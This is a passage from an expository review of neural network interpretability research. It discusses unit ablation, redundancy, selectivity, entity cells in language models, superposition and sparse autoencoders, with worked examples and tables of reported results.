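Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier trained on 365 kinds of place. The layer has 512 units. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training pictures, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new pictures. They measured how well the network separated that class from all the others, weighting the two sides equally so that guessing scores 50%.

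For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The scores were:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units therefore eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing, and removing 20 eliminated almost 90% of it. Keeping only those 20 units preserved almost 90%. Results were similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced its score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered the score by only 3.6 points.

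About 4% of the layer's units are both nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for telling one kind of place from the rest. With 20 units for each of 365 classes, the average unit is shared by about 14 classes. The units that best matched a labelled concept also mattered to the most classes. The layer seems to represent places with a sparse distributed code, built from units that are closer to a local code for things like snow.

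That description depends on the labels being right, which Gale and colleagues had reason to doubt for other networks. Bau and colleagues checked the label of unit 150, which seemed to respond to aeroplanes, by testing the unit on pictures from ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. A threshold on the unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, or an informedness of 0.71. This is good for a single unit but lower than the 0.82 of AlexNet's monarch unit.

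A change too slight for a person to notice made the network label a picture of a ski resort "bedroom". The change reduced the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered pictures, the units that changed most were those that the removal experiments had found important for the old and new labels.

### Switching units on

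In a classifier, we can only see a unit's effect on the label. Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures of churches, where the effect is visible in the picture. When they removed the 20 units most closely associated with trees, out of 512 in one layer, the area covered by trees in 10,000 generated pictures shrank by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. Some trees remained, so these 20 units aren't strictly necessary for generating them. In a similar network that generates kitchens, windows often appeared while the unit most specific to them was inactive.

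Forcing 20 "door" units on at one position in the picture usually added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree added almost nothing. The units are therefore sufficient for a door only where the rest of the network's activity allows one. Any claim that a unit is sufficient has a similar limit, because the unit's effect depends on the other units and may change with their activity.

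### Why removing one unit may do nothing

Suppose three identical units each send a signal of 1 when a picture contains a bed, and a later unit switches on if the total exceeds 1.5. Removing any one of the three leaves a total of 2, so the later unit still switches on. An experimenter who tested them one by one would conclude that none of them matters, yet removing two stops the later unit from responding to beds. Flipping the sign of a unit's activation can instead make a dispensable unit look necessary. If the experimenter multiplies one unit's activation by −3, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the later unit stays off.

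Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, make the first of these points about the earlier studies, including Morcos's own. They cite Amjad, Liu and Geiger, who also found that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict the effect of removing it alone. But when Amjad and colleagues removed more and more units together, selectivity seemed to be beneficial.

Some training methods encourage redundancy. *Dropout* silences a random share of a layer's units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any particular one. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could cope by making just enough copies of its information to survive losing that share. In their digit networks, accuracy on the training set hardly fell until they had removed about the same share of units as dropout had silenced. When they removed more, accuracy fell much faster in networks trained on shuffled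 labels than in those trained on correct ones.

Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half the units of the last convolutional layer. Removing a unit from that layer then did much less damage to any single class than it had without dropout, but removing one from the layer before did more. Someone who examined only the last layer would have concluded that the network no longer relied on specialised units.

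Redundancy differs from compensation, in which the rest of the network changes to make up for a loss. Compensation can complicate experiments on brains, which keep learning after an injury, but the weights of an artificial network stay fixed unless someone retrains it. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, deleted individual weights rather than whole units and then retrained their networks. After they removed the largest tenth of the weights, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level even with retraining. Nearly all of this lasting loss came from roughly the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the rest of that tenth. Such recovery shows that a part is replaceable, but the network may still have been using it before the deletion.

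A network can also use a feature without needing any one of the units that carry it. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, reports this for a small language model in which some units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". The features these units track affect what the model does, but the units are individually redundant.

### Redundancy without copies

Units can be redundant without being copies of each other. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied a network that turns a picture of a face into 512 activations, which a program can compare with those for another picture. They tested it on 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people. The 512 units are too few for each person to have a separate one, so the researchers asked how widely the information about each person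 is spread across them.

The researchers kept a random selection of units and deleted the rest, doing this 50 times for each size of selection. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that two pictures of the same person get a higher similarity score than two pictures of different people, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was almost 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two, and it hardly depended on which units were left.

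Most pairs of units had weakly correlated activations, with 95% of the correlations between −0.17 and 0.17, so each unit provides different information about who is in the picture rather than duplicating the others. On average, differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's activation, compared with about 16% expected by chance with this many people and pictures.

With an accuracy of 0.95, if the program searched for a person among one picture of each of the 3,531 people, about 175 strangers would typically score higher than the right person. Sixteen random units are enough to narrow the search but not to identify someone, as expected from a distributed code.

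The same units also carry information about gender and the angle of the face, but each unit carries much less of it. Gender accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in a typical unit, and viewing angle for 0.2%. All 512 units together predicted gender with 91% accuracy and the angle to within about 7 degrees, but 32 random units predicted the angle no better than chance. The number of units a network can lose therefore depends on the task, and someone who tested only identification would think that almost all of these units were dispensable.

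### Training networks to be less selective

Removing units from a finished network can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term for selectivity to the error that training reduces:

quantity to minimise = error − α × average class selectivity

With a negative α, training penalises selective units, and with a positive α it rewards them. They trained 20 networks for each value.

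An 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, normally had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Penalising selectivity with α at −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A unit with a score of 0.35 responds on average about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others, and one with a score of 0.12 only about 1.3 times as strongly. In a network for ten classes, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2% in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, and on Tiny ImageNet the largest reward reduced it to about 25%.

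The penalty might have moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Most of the selectivity had therefore disappeared, but in those two layers it may have moved to combinations of units.

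Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is convincing for their measure, but the measure compares only average activations for whole classes. A unit that responds equally to half of ten classes, because they all contain wheels, scores only 0.38. Units that each score zero can still determine the answer together, like the letter units for "wig" and "leg", each of which is active for one word and one non-word. The experiment shows only that a network can learn to perform well without selective units. Ordinary networks have such units and may still depend on them, as the results for ski resorts suggest.

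### Groups of face-selective units

Neuroscientists usually study face selectivity in whole brain regions, and two studies from 2026 took a similar approach to neural networks. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) arranged the units of an existing model for pictures, sound and text on a simulated sheet, then trained it further so that neighbouring units would respond alike. Clusters formed for faces, scenes and other categories. Driving or suppressing a cluster selectively biased or impaired the model's perception.

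The 339 units in the face cluster were not very selective. Their average responses to faces and to the other categories differed by 0.36 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random face would excite such a unit more than a random item from the other categories only about 60% of the time. A group of units can evidently have a specific effect even if its members are poor detectors. But the extra training was designed to create clusters, so the result doesn't show that other networks contain them.

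In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) found units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in all 36 trained networks they examined. They then used the networks' activations to predict how strongly the matching regions of the human brain respond to photographs. Removing the selective units didn't make the predictions worse, and predictions from the selective units alone weren't as good as those from the whole layer.

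However, they fitted a new prediction formula after each removal, so the formula could rely on the remaining units instead. The result shows that the relevant information is also available elsewhere in the layer. The researchers didn't test whether the network uses the selective units for its own task. The same problem affected the analysis of monkeys that sorted trees from non-trees.

Their comparison of response patterns is more informative. When people looked at the same 515 photographs, activity in their face areas rose and fell in nearly the same way, with a typical correlation of 0.98 between people after correction for noise. The face-selective units of even the best network fell short of this by 0.32. So the effect of removing face-selective units from one of these networks is a poor guide to what happens when a person's face area is damaged.

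### Entity cells in language models

The closest match to Lettvin's operation so far is a study of language models. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", single units that give a model access to what it has learned about one person, place or thing. They searched seven models for the cells of 200 popular entities, such as Barack Obama, Paris and *Toy Story*. Their main results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and more than half a million units of the kind they searched.

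They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and recorded every unit's activation a at the last fragment of the name. To put all units on the same scale, they used each unit's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 general prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

They then gave each unit a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where both statistics are taken over the prompts about the same entity. A high score means that the unit's activation is far from its usual level and about equally far for every prompt. The unit with the highest score became the candidate cell for that entity. For 99% of entities it was in the first six layers, although the search covered all 28.

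The score used only two prompts per entity, so a unit can score highly just because two values happen to be close together. A unit with z-values of 5 and 5.1 scores twice as high as one with 20 and 24. The score also doesn't check whether the unit responds to other entities. Troy and Helen of Troy had the same cell, as did Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. These cells might respond to related things, like the neuron that responded to two actresses from *Friends*, or they might respond to the last word of the name, which is the same in each pair and is where the researchers measured.

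However, the cells can't all be detectors of particular words. Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. This is good evidence of invariance, though only for the few names tested this way. Most entities had different cells, so the method wasn't just finding units that respond to any famous name.

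To test whether a cell is necessary for recalling facts about its entity, Yona and colleagues multiplied the cell's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the entity's cell this way substantially impaired recall about that entity without disrupting the model in general.

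This doesn't show that the cells are necessary, because the strongest suppression changes a cell far more than removing it would. Setting an activation a to zero changes it by −a, but multiplying it by −3 changes it by −4a. Like the flipped bed unit, a cell suppressed this way could cancel the contributions of several others that would have been enough without it. The result shows that each of the 131 cells has a strong and fairly specific influence on recall, but not how many of them the model could do without.

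To test whether switching on a cell was enough to produce a correct answer, they replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the model's internal state at the X to an average over many entities, and then forced one cell on. A trial counted as a success if the first fragment of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable continuations. They used only the 109 questions, out of 262 about the 131 entities, on which the model succeeded when given the real name. Forcing the right cell on succeeded on 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% for the average state alone and 1.8% for a cell that belonged to a different entity. A single cell worked for 41 of 79 entities, and using more cells added only one entity.

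The researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal shift away from the average, and reported the one that worked best. This inflates the success rate, but not nearly enough to explain the difference, since nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would succeed at least once about 15% of the time. A greater limitation is that the average state already identifies X as an entity for the later layers, so the cell only has to specify which one. As with the doors, the cell is sufficient only in the right context. The facts about the entity may be spread over many later units that the cell gives access to.

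The effects were much weaker in most of the other models. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. The results for unrelated models were as follows, with up to five cells forced on at once and a stricter definition of success, based on the probability of the answer:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Entities for which forcing the cells on then worked |
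|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing the Obama cell also impaired recall about Trump, so even its better score for switching cells on isn't evidence that its cells are as specific as those in Qwen2.5. These models may spread the same knowledge over more units, which a search for one cell per entity would miss.

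The entities were also very famous. Paris and Barack Obama appear very often in a model's training text, and the study doesn't show whether an obscure village or a minor politician also has its own cell. Lettvin's patient, by contrast, had a cell for his mother, whom few other people knew.

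## When does training give a concept its own unit, and when does it spread it?

Qwen2.5-7B seems to have an influential unit for each of many famous people and places, while other language models of similar size have far fewer such units. Training only adjusts weights to reduce error, so a concept gets its own unit if that leads to less error than spreading it out, or if training happens to find that solution first. Sharing units helps when a network has more features than units, but separate units may help when it has to represent several things at once.

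### Three features in two units

*Superposition* means storing more features than a layer has units by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small trained networks. When features outnumber units, a network can make units respond to several features or ignore some of the features, although *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that units have to respond to several. Whether sharing units or ignoring features is better depends on how often the features occur together.

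Suppose a layer with two units has to represent whether a photograph shows the grandmother (g), the sea (s) and a bus (b), each of which is 1 if present and 0 if not. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 on a graph of the two activations, at 120 degrees to the other two arrows. The activations are then

a₁ = g − ½s − ½b

a₂ = 0.87s − 0.87b

To read a feature, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and adds the results. For the grandmother, the total is g − ½s − ½b, and for the sea it is s − ½g − ½b. The unit then sets the total to zero if it is negative.

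| In the photograph | Totals for grandmother, sea, bus | Readings after negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Grandmother and sea | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the readings are perfect. With two equally strong features, each reads at half strength, and if one is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears. With all three, the arrows cancel and both activations are zero, as they are for a photograph that shows none of the features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no read-out of any kind can tell those two cases apart.

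To see when sharing pays, suppose each feature appears independently in a share p of the photographs. Measure the error as the squared difference between reading and truth, added up over the three features. Two features together cause an error of ½ and all three cause an error of 3, so the average error is

3p²(1 − p) × ½ + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give the grandmother and the sea a unit each and always guess p for the bus, which has an average error of p(1 − p). Sharing is better if p is below one third. If each feature appears in 5% of photographs, sharing reduces the error from 0.0475 to 0.0039, a factor of 12. The errors from sharing are caused by features occurring together, not by how common each one is. If every photograph showed exactly one of the three, sharing would cause no errors.

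Removing the negative totals is essential. Without that step, according to a bound from Shi and colleagues, even the best weighted sums would leave an average error of at least p(1 − p) here, which is no better than ignoring the bus.

### What small networks learned

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two units and reconstruct them, with some features counting more towards the error than others. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. The researchers varied sparsity (how often features were absent) directly, so the experiment tests whether it causes these changes, though only with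 artificial data.

Importance matters too. In a related model that Shi and colleagues describe, the best solution gives the most important features their own dimensions, lets those in between share dimensions, and drops the least important. Sharing is optimal there only if the features' values are more prone to extremes than values drawn from a bell curve. A feature that is either present or absent, and usually absent, meets this condition if it is present in less than about 21% of inputs.

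Theory from 2026 has made the limits of sharing units more precise. Garg and colleagues, whose result the survey reports, asked how many units a layer needs if one fixed set of weights must read every feature accurately, whichever features are active. If the number of features active at once stays fixed, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units. But the number of units needed grows almost with the square of the number active at once, so doubling that number requires roughly four times as many units. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between features that often occur together isn't always harmful, because each can help reconstruct the others.

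How training measures error can also change the code. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), also in the survey, trained a network with 50 units to apply a simple function to each of 100 rarely active features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest, as it would if each unit served one feature. With errors raised to the fourth power, it handled all 100, with five to seven units for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each unit. A higher power penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, which discourages ignoring any feature. The network also relied on this code. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's units, the strongest output moved to that other feature in every pair they tested.

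A unit can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other causes, one of which is that features lie at right angles to each other but not along the units' axes. Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemanticity can also arise by accident, when random starting weights put two features on the same unit. Training may leave them there even if there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

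### When patterns blend

In the triangle, a full photograph looks like an empty one. The *superposition catastrophe*, described earlier, is a related problem but a different idea from superposition. Suppose four units represent four words:

A = 1100, B = 0011, C = 1010, D = 0101

If A and B are active together, their patterns add up to 1111. The patterns of C and D also add up to 1111, so the layer's activity doesn't show which pair is present. With one unit per word (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001), the two pairs produce 1100 and 0011.

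Bowers and colleagues argued in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) that short-term memory favours selective units. They trained a *recurrent* network, whose hidden layer feeds back into itself and so can retain earlier inputs. When the network had to hold several words at once, it learned highly selective units for letters and words. Vankov and Bowers (2017) reported in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* that the number of these units rose with the number of words to be held. Networks that learned words one at a time did not develop such units.

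The follow-up study, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues' *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), found that having to hold several words at once isn't enough to make a network develop selective units. The networks had 200 hidden units, and their training words came from a set of 1,000 possible three-letter words, made from 30 letters (some of them double letters such as "ea"). Some networks learned to repeat lists of up to nine words in order, while others saw only one word at a time. The training vocabulary had either 30 words or 300.

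For each hidden unit, they calculated the smallest gap between its activation for any word with a particular letter and its activation for any word without it. The maximum score is 1, and any score above zero means that the unit separates the two groups perfectly. No hidden unit that Gale and colleagues examined in AlexNet did this.

| Training | Vocabulary | Units scoring above 0.5 | Recall of new words |
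|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 0 | 81% |
| One word at a time | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Lists | 30 | 0 | Very poor |
| Lists | 300 | 14 | Nearly as good as for familiar words |

The network that learned lists from 30 words seems to have resolved ambiguous blends by favouring familiar words, which would also explain why it failed on new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit the same blend for that to work. Bowers and colleagues think that the network then had to learn local codes, and that these let it repeat new words. Five repetitions of the experiment gave the same pattern, with an average of 12.4 units above 0.5 in the last condition and none in the others.

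Even that network was mostly distributed. Only 33 of its 200 units scored above 0.1, and four of those switched off for their letter instead of on. The selective units represented letters, so the code for words was still distributed.

Removing one of the 29 units that switched on for a letter made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words with that letter, and on almost none of the other words. The more selective units tended to matter less. Removing one of the 14 with the highest selectivity scores caused failures on an average of 16% of the words with its letter, compared with 33% for the other 15. One unit for "i" scored 0.99, but removing it caused no failures, while removing another that scored 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i". Removing the only unit for "x" also had no effect, so the network must have represented "x" in some other way.

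### Is it the blending, or something else?

The list networks also trained for much longer. The one with selective units had 15 million trials, while the 200-unit networks that saw single words had at most one million. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) later reported that units become more selective as training continues, so the longer training could have contributed to the selectivity.

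Bowers and colleagues tried to rule out training time as a cause by using smaller hidden layers to make the single-word task harder, and found no units with selectivity above 0.5. But the only one of these networks that trained for more than a million trials had 10 hidden units, too few to give each of 30 letters its own, so training time could still be a cause. Their explanation gets better support from a prediction they made about earlier memory networks. They expected selective units in the networks that could repeat new items but not in the others, and rebuilding the networks confirmed this.

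Gale and colleagues also object that these recurrent networks were tiny compared with AlexNet, so AlexNet may lack such units because of its size, not because it sees one picture at a time. They reply that other researchers have reported selective units in larger recurrent networks, including language models. Lakretz and colleagues, for example, found units for grammatical number and sentence structure, and called them grandmother cells. These reports show that selective units aren't confined to tiny networks, but they don't test why such units form, and Gale and colleagues had not yet applied their own strict measures to the reported units. They also mention selective units in picture-generating networks, where the superposition catastrophe doesn't arise. Size can't explain the contrast within Bowers's experiment, since the networks that learned lists and those that learned single words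 were the same size.

The most direct challenge is a doctoral thesis from the same university, *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. Martin (2021) varied the pressure from the superposition catastrophe and found that increasing it did not produce more highly selective units. The effect Bowers and colleagues found may therefore depend on details of their networks or training.

Memory can also coexist with shared units. Sharma and colleagues (2026), whom Shi and colleagues discuss, studied recurrent networks that had a two-dimensional memory and had to repeat rarely active features after a delay. In the solutions they analysed, the networks kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps and one with longer delays. Three features cannot each have their own dimension in a two-dimensional memory, so the networks with a one-step delay dropped two features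 while the other three still shared dimensions.

### Why units, and not just separate directions?

The superposition catastrophe is an argument against patterns that add up to the same total, but this alone doesn't require one unit per item. Take the patterns

A = 1111, B = 1100, C = 1010, D = 1001

Every unit takes part in at least two of them, but each pair has a different total. For instance, A and B give 2211, and A and C give 2121. Later layers can recover the pair as long as activations add together. If a unit can only be on or off, both pairs produce 1111, and later layers again can't tell them apart. Bowers's networks used hidden units whose activations could not exceed 1, which may have made separate units more useful than separate directions.

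More generally, units can be special because a network applies a *non-linear* function, one that does more than scale and add, to each unit separately. In a purely linear layer, we could rotate the axes and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the network computes. The triangle could point in any direction because its two units only scale and add.

A non-linear function breaks this symmetry because its result depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two units have totals of 1 and −1. Turning negative totals into zero leaves 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of about 1.41 and 0. Neither is negative, so the function changes nothing, and rotating back returns 1 and −1. A feature with its own unit can also have its own threshold, whereas a threshold on a shared unit affects every feature that uses it.

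Elhage and colleagues call such axes a *privileged basis*. They argue that in a *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, features have some reason to line up with units in the *feed-forward layers*, which apply a non-linear function to each unit. The *residual stream*, by contrast, is a list of numbers for each piece of text, which every layer reads from and adds to. The model's computation doesn't act on these numbers one by one, so it gives no reason to expect any one of them to represent a concept. Training could still favour some axes, because common training algorithms adjust the step size for each weight separately.

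The contrast fits an experiment by Bau and colleagues, in which rotating a convolutional layer's axes eliminated 80% of its concept detectors. A privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues say this alignment seems rare in large language models, and they suspect superposition is the reason.

### Networks that see one item at a time

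Gale, Martin and Bowers found perfectly selective units in simple feed-forward networks, which have no feedback and process each input separately. The superposition catastrophe therefore can't be the only cause of such units. Their networks sorted artificial patterns of 500 ones and zeros into ten categories. In each category, 50 positions were always one and the rest were random. Usually up to 10% of the hidden units separated one category perfectly from the others.

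Because they had made the data themselves, they could change one condition at a time:

- *Shared features.* When they randomly switched off some of the 50 shared positions, the number of selective units fell. It reached zero at about 40%, although those positions were still on almost twice as often as the others.
- *Examples and sparsity.* Fewer training examples led to more selective units, as did inputs with fewer ones.
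- *Outputs.* Networks with one output unit per category developed far fewer selective hidden units than networks that had to produce a distributed pattern for each category.
- *Dropout.* Randomly silencing units during training had little effect at ordinary levels. The average number of selective units was 18.4 without dropout, 16.1 with 20% dropout and 20.7 with 50%, but it rose to 34.5 with 70% and 73.8 with 90%.

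The result for outputs is the most relevant to image classifiers, which have one output per class. Gale, Martin and Bowers suggest that a network needs only a few local codes and so learns fewer when the output layer already provides them. They also suggest that dropout favours local codes because silencing 20% of the units always damages a fully distributed pattern but leaves any given unit intact 80% of the time. The experiments establish the effects but don't test these explanations. From the same results, they predicted that deep networks would have local codes in their middle and higher layers but not in the last one before the output. When Gale and colleagues later tested AlexNet, they found no perfectly selective units in the last hidden layer, as predicted, but also none in the two layers before it.

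Vankov and Bowers trained feed-forward networks on random pairs of patterns in 36 conditions and found no selective units. This counts against another old idea, that networks need local codes to learn arbitrary associations, such as which name goes with which face, because similar inputs must then lead to quite different outputs. They also found no selective units when ten patterns shared each output, even if those ten were very similar. Selective units appeared only when the inputs were photographs of faces. An average of six units became selective, each for one person, when all ten photographs of a person had the same output, but none did when every photograph had its own output. Vankov and Bowers say they don't know why.

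Martin's results suggest that selectivity depends on how much the members of a class have in common. In one experiment with artificial data, a class's units were more selective the more its members resembled each other relative to members of other classes, with a correlation of 0.99. In another, Martin trained networks to read handwritten digits with some of the labels shuffled. The average unit's best informedness fell from 0.50 with correct labels to 0.29 when eight of the ten digits had shuffled labels. Part of that fall may have occurred because the smaller networks never learned the shuffled labels properly.

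This does not necessarily contradict Vankov and Bowers, whose similar patterns produced no selective units. They counted only units that separated a category perfectly and by a wide margin, whereas informedness rises gradually. Similarity within a class may make many units somewhat more selective without making any of them pass the stricter test.

### Training for units with one meaning

If units have several meanings because there are too few of them, adding units should reduce the number of meanings each one has. Kong and colleagues (2026), whose work is summarised in a survey by Shi and colleagues, split units into several smaller ones with fewer connections each, while keeping the total number of non-zero weights the same. On simple logical tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where units had many features to share. The same change improved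 image classifiers. Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity for classes always lowered accuracy, but they didn't add units, so their networks had no extra room for separate features. Kong and colleagues changed both the number of units and the connections per unit, and the survey doesn't separate the two effects.

Elhage and colleagues also predicted that *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their units for each input, would show less superposition. Extra units add little computation when they are inactive, so there is less need for concepts to share them. Shi and colleagues looked for but found no direct test of this prediction.

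Researchers have changed sparsity, error measures, vocabulary, outputs and dropout in small networks and seen the code change. It is still conjecture that the same causes apply in large language models. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. It is also conjecture that the brain has selective cells because of short-term memory. Bowers and colleagues say the evidence for such cells has to come from neuroscience, and offer their networks only to explain why a brain might have them.

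## Are directions across many units better units of explanation than neurons?

If training spreads a concept over several units, studying the units one at a time will reveal only fragments of it. Many researchers therefore study directions instead, often by training a second network to find them. The directions this network finds can look more coherent than single units, and some match narrow concepts that no single unit represents. It is less clear that the original network computes with these directions. In the feed-forward layers of language models, ordinary units seem about as good as these directions for tracing how the model reaches an answer.

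### Random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was an early challenge to treating single units as the units of explanation. In AlexNet and a network that reads handwritten digits, the researchers ranked held-out images by the activation of one unit, then by a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the activations in a layer. The highest-ranked digits for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers saw no difference in kind between units and random directions, and concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

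They saw a parallel in networks that represent words as lists of numbers. In the best-known example, which Elhage and colleagues also cite, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". This arithmetic works equally well after the axes are rotated, so it is evidence for directions but not for single units.

The test with pictures is weaker. Szegedy and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and almost any direction can have top pictures that look alike. Suppose a layer produces similar activations for all photographs of the grandmother, and different but also similar activations for all photographs of buses. The photograph furthest along a random direction will belong to one of these groups, and the runners-up will mostly come from the same group. The top pictures will then look alike even if the network doesn't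 use that direction. Szegedy and colleagues noted that such pictures don't show how a direction behaves on other inputs.

Bau and colleagues did find a difference when they counted concept detectors instead of judging by eye. The count fell as they rotated AlexNet's axes further. The longer version of their paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, reports a significant drop in a second network too. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesising images that excite units, reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do, which fits both results.

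But random directions are a weak comparison. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16 in size, whereas a useful direction might combine only three units.

### How dictionary learning works

*Dictionary learning* is a way to find such directions without deciding in advance what they should represent. It approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions:

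a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here a is the list of the layer's activations for one input, each d is a direction, and each z is the amount of that direction in the input. The set of directions, called the *dictionary*, is the same for all inputs. The z's change from one input to the next, and most of them should be zero. There can be many more directions than units.

To find the dictionary, researchers collect the layer's activations for a large number of inputs. They then adjust the directions and the amounts together to make the following as small as possible, added up over all inputs:

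(squared difference between a and the sum) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises the use of many directions, with λ setting how heavily. The amounts can't be negative. The directions also need a fixed length, because otherwise doubling a direction's length and halving its amount would give the same sum at a lower penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says implementations often fix the lengths for this kind of reason.

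The earlier example of three features in two units shows how this helps. For a photograph of the grandmother by the sea, simple weighted sums give both features half strength. But if the three arrows must add up exactly to the photograph's activations, with no negative amounts, the solution with the smallest total amount is the correct one, a full grandmother arrow plus a full sea arrow. A photograph with all three features is still misread as containing none of them, because its activations are zero and the smallest total that produces zero uses no arrows.

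Working out the cheapest combination for every input is slow. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to estimate it in one step:

z = f(Wa + b)

â = Dz + c

The first line, the *encoder*, turns the activations into amounts. The second, the *decoder*, turns the amounts back into an approximation â of the activations. The columns of D are the learned directions. Training adjusts W, D, b and c. In the simplest design, f sets negative numbers to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest amounts, and a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps only those above a learned threshold. Researchers usually call the elements of z "features", though the original network may not represent or use them.

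In the example with three arrows, no encoder of the simplest kind can correctly estimate, in one step, both every feature on its own and every pair of features. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the encoder restricts which solutions an autoencoder can reach.

Another method is *non-negative matrix factorisation*. It puts the activations for n images into a table A, with one row per image and one column per unit, and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

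A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each column of D is again a direction, and each row of Z lists the amounts for one image. This method doesn't explicitly penalize using many directions, but the amounts tend to be sparse because nothing negative can cancel an unwanted contribution.

Like neurons, directions can have several meanings. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that if a network has more features than units, some feature directions must be polysemantic, like the overlapping arrows in the two-unit example.

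### Do directions look clearer to people?

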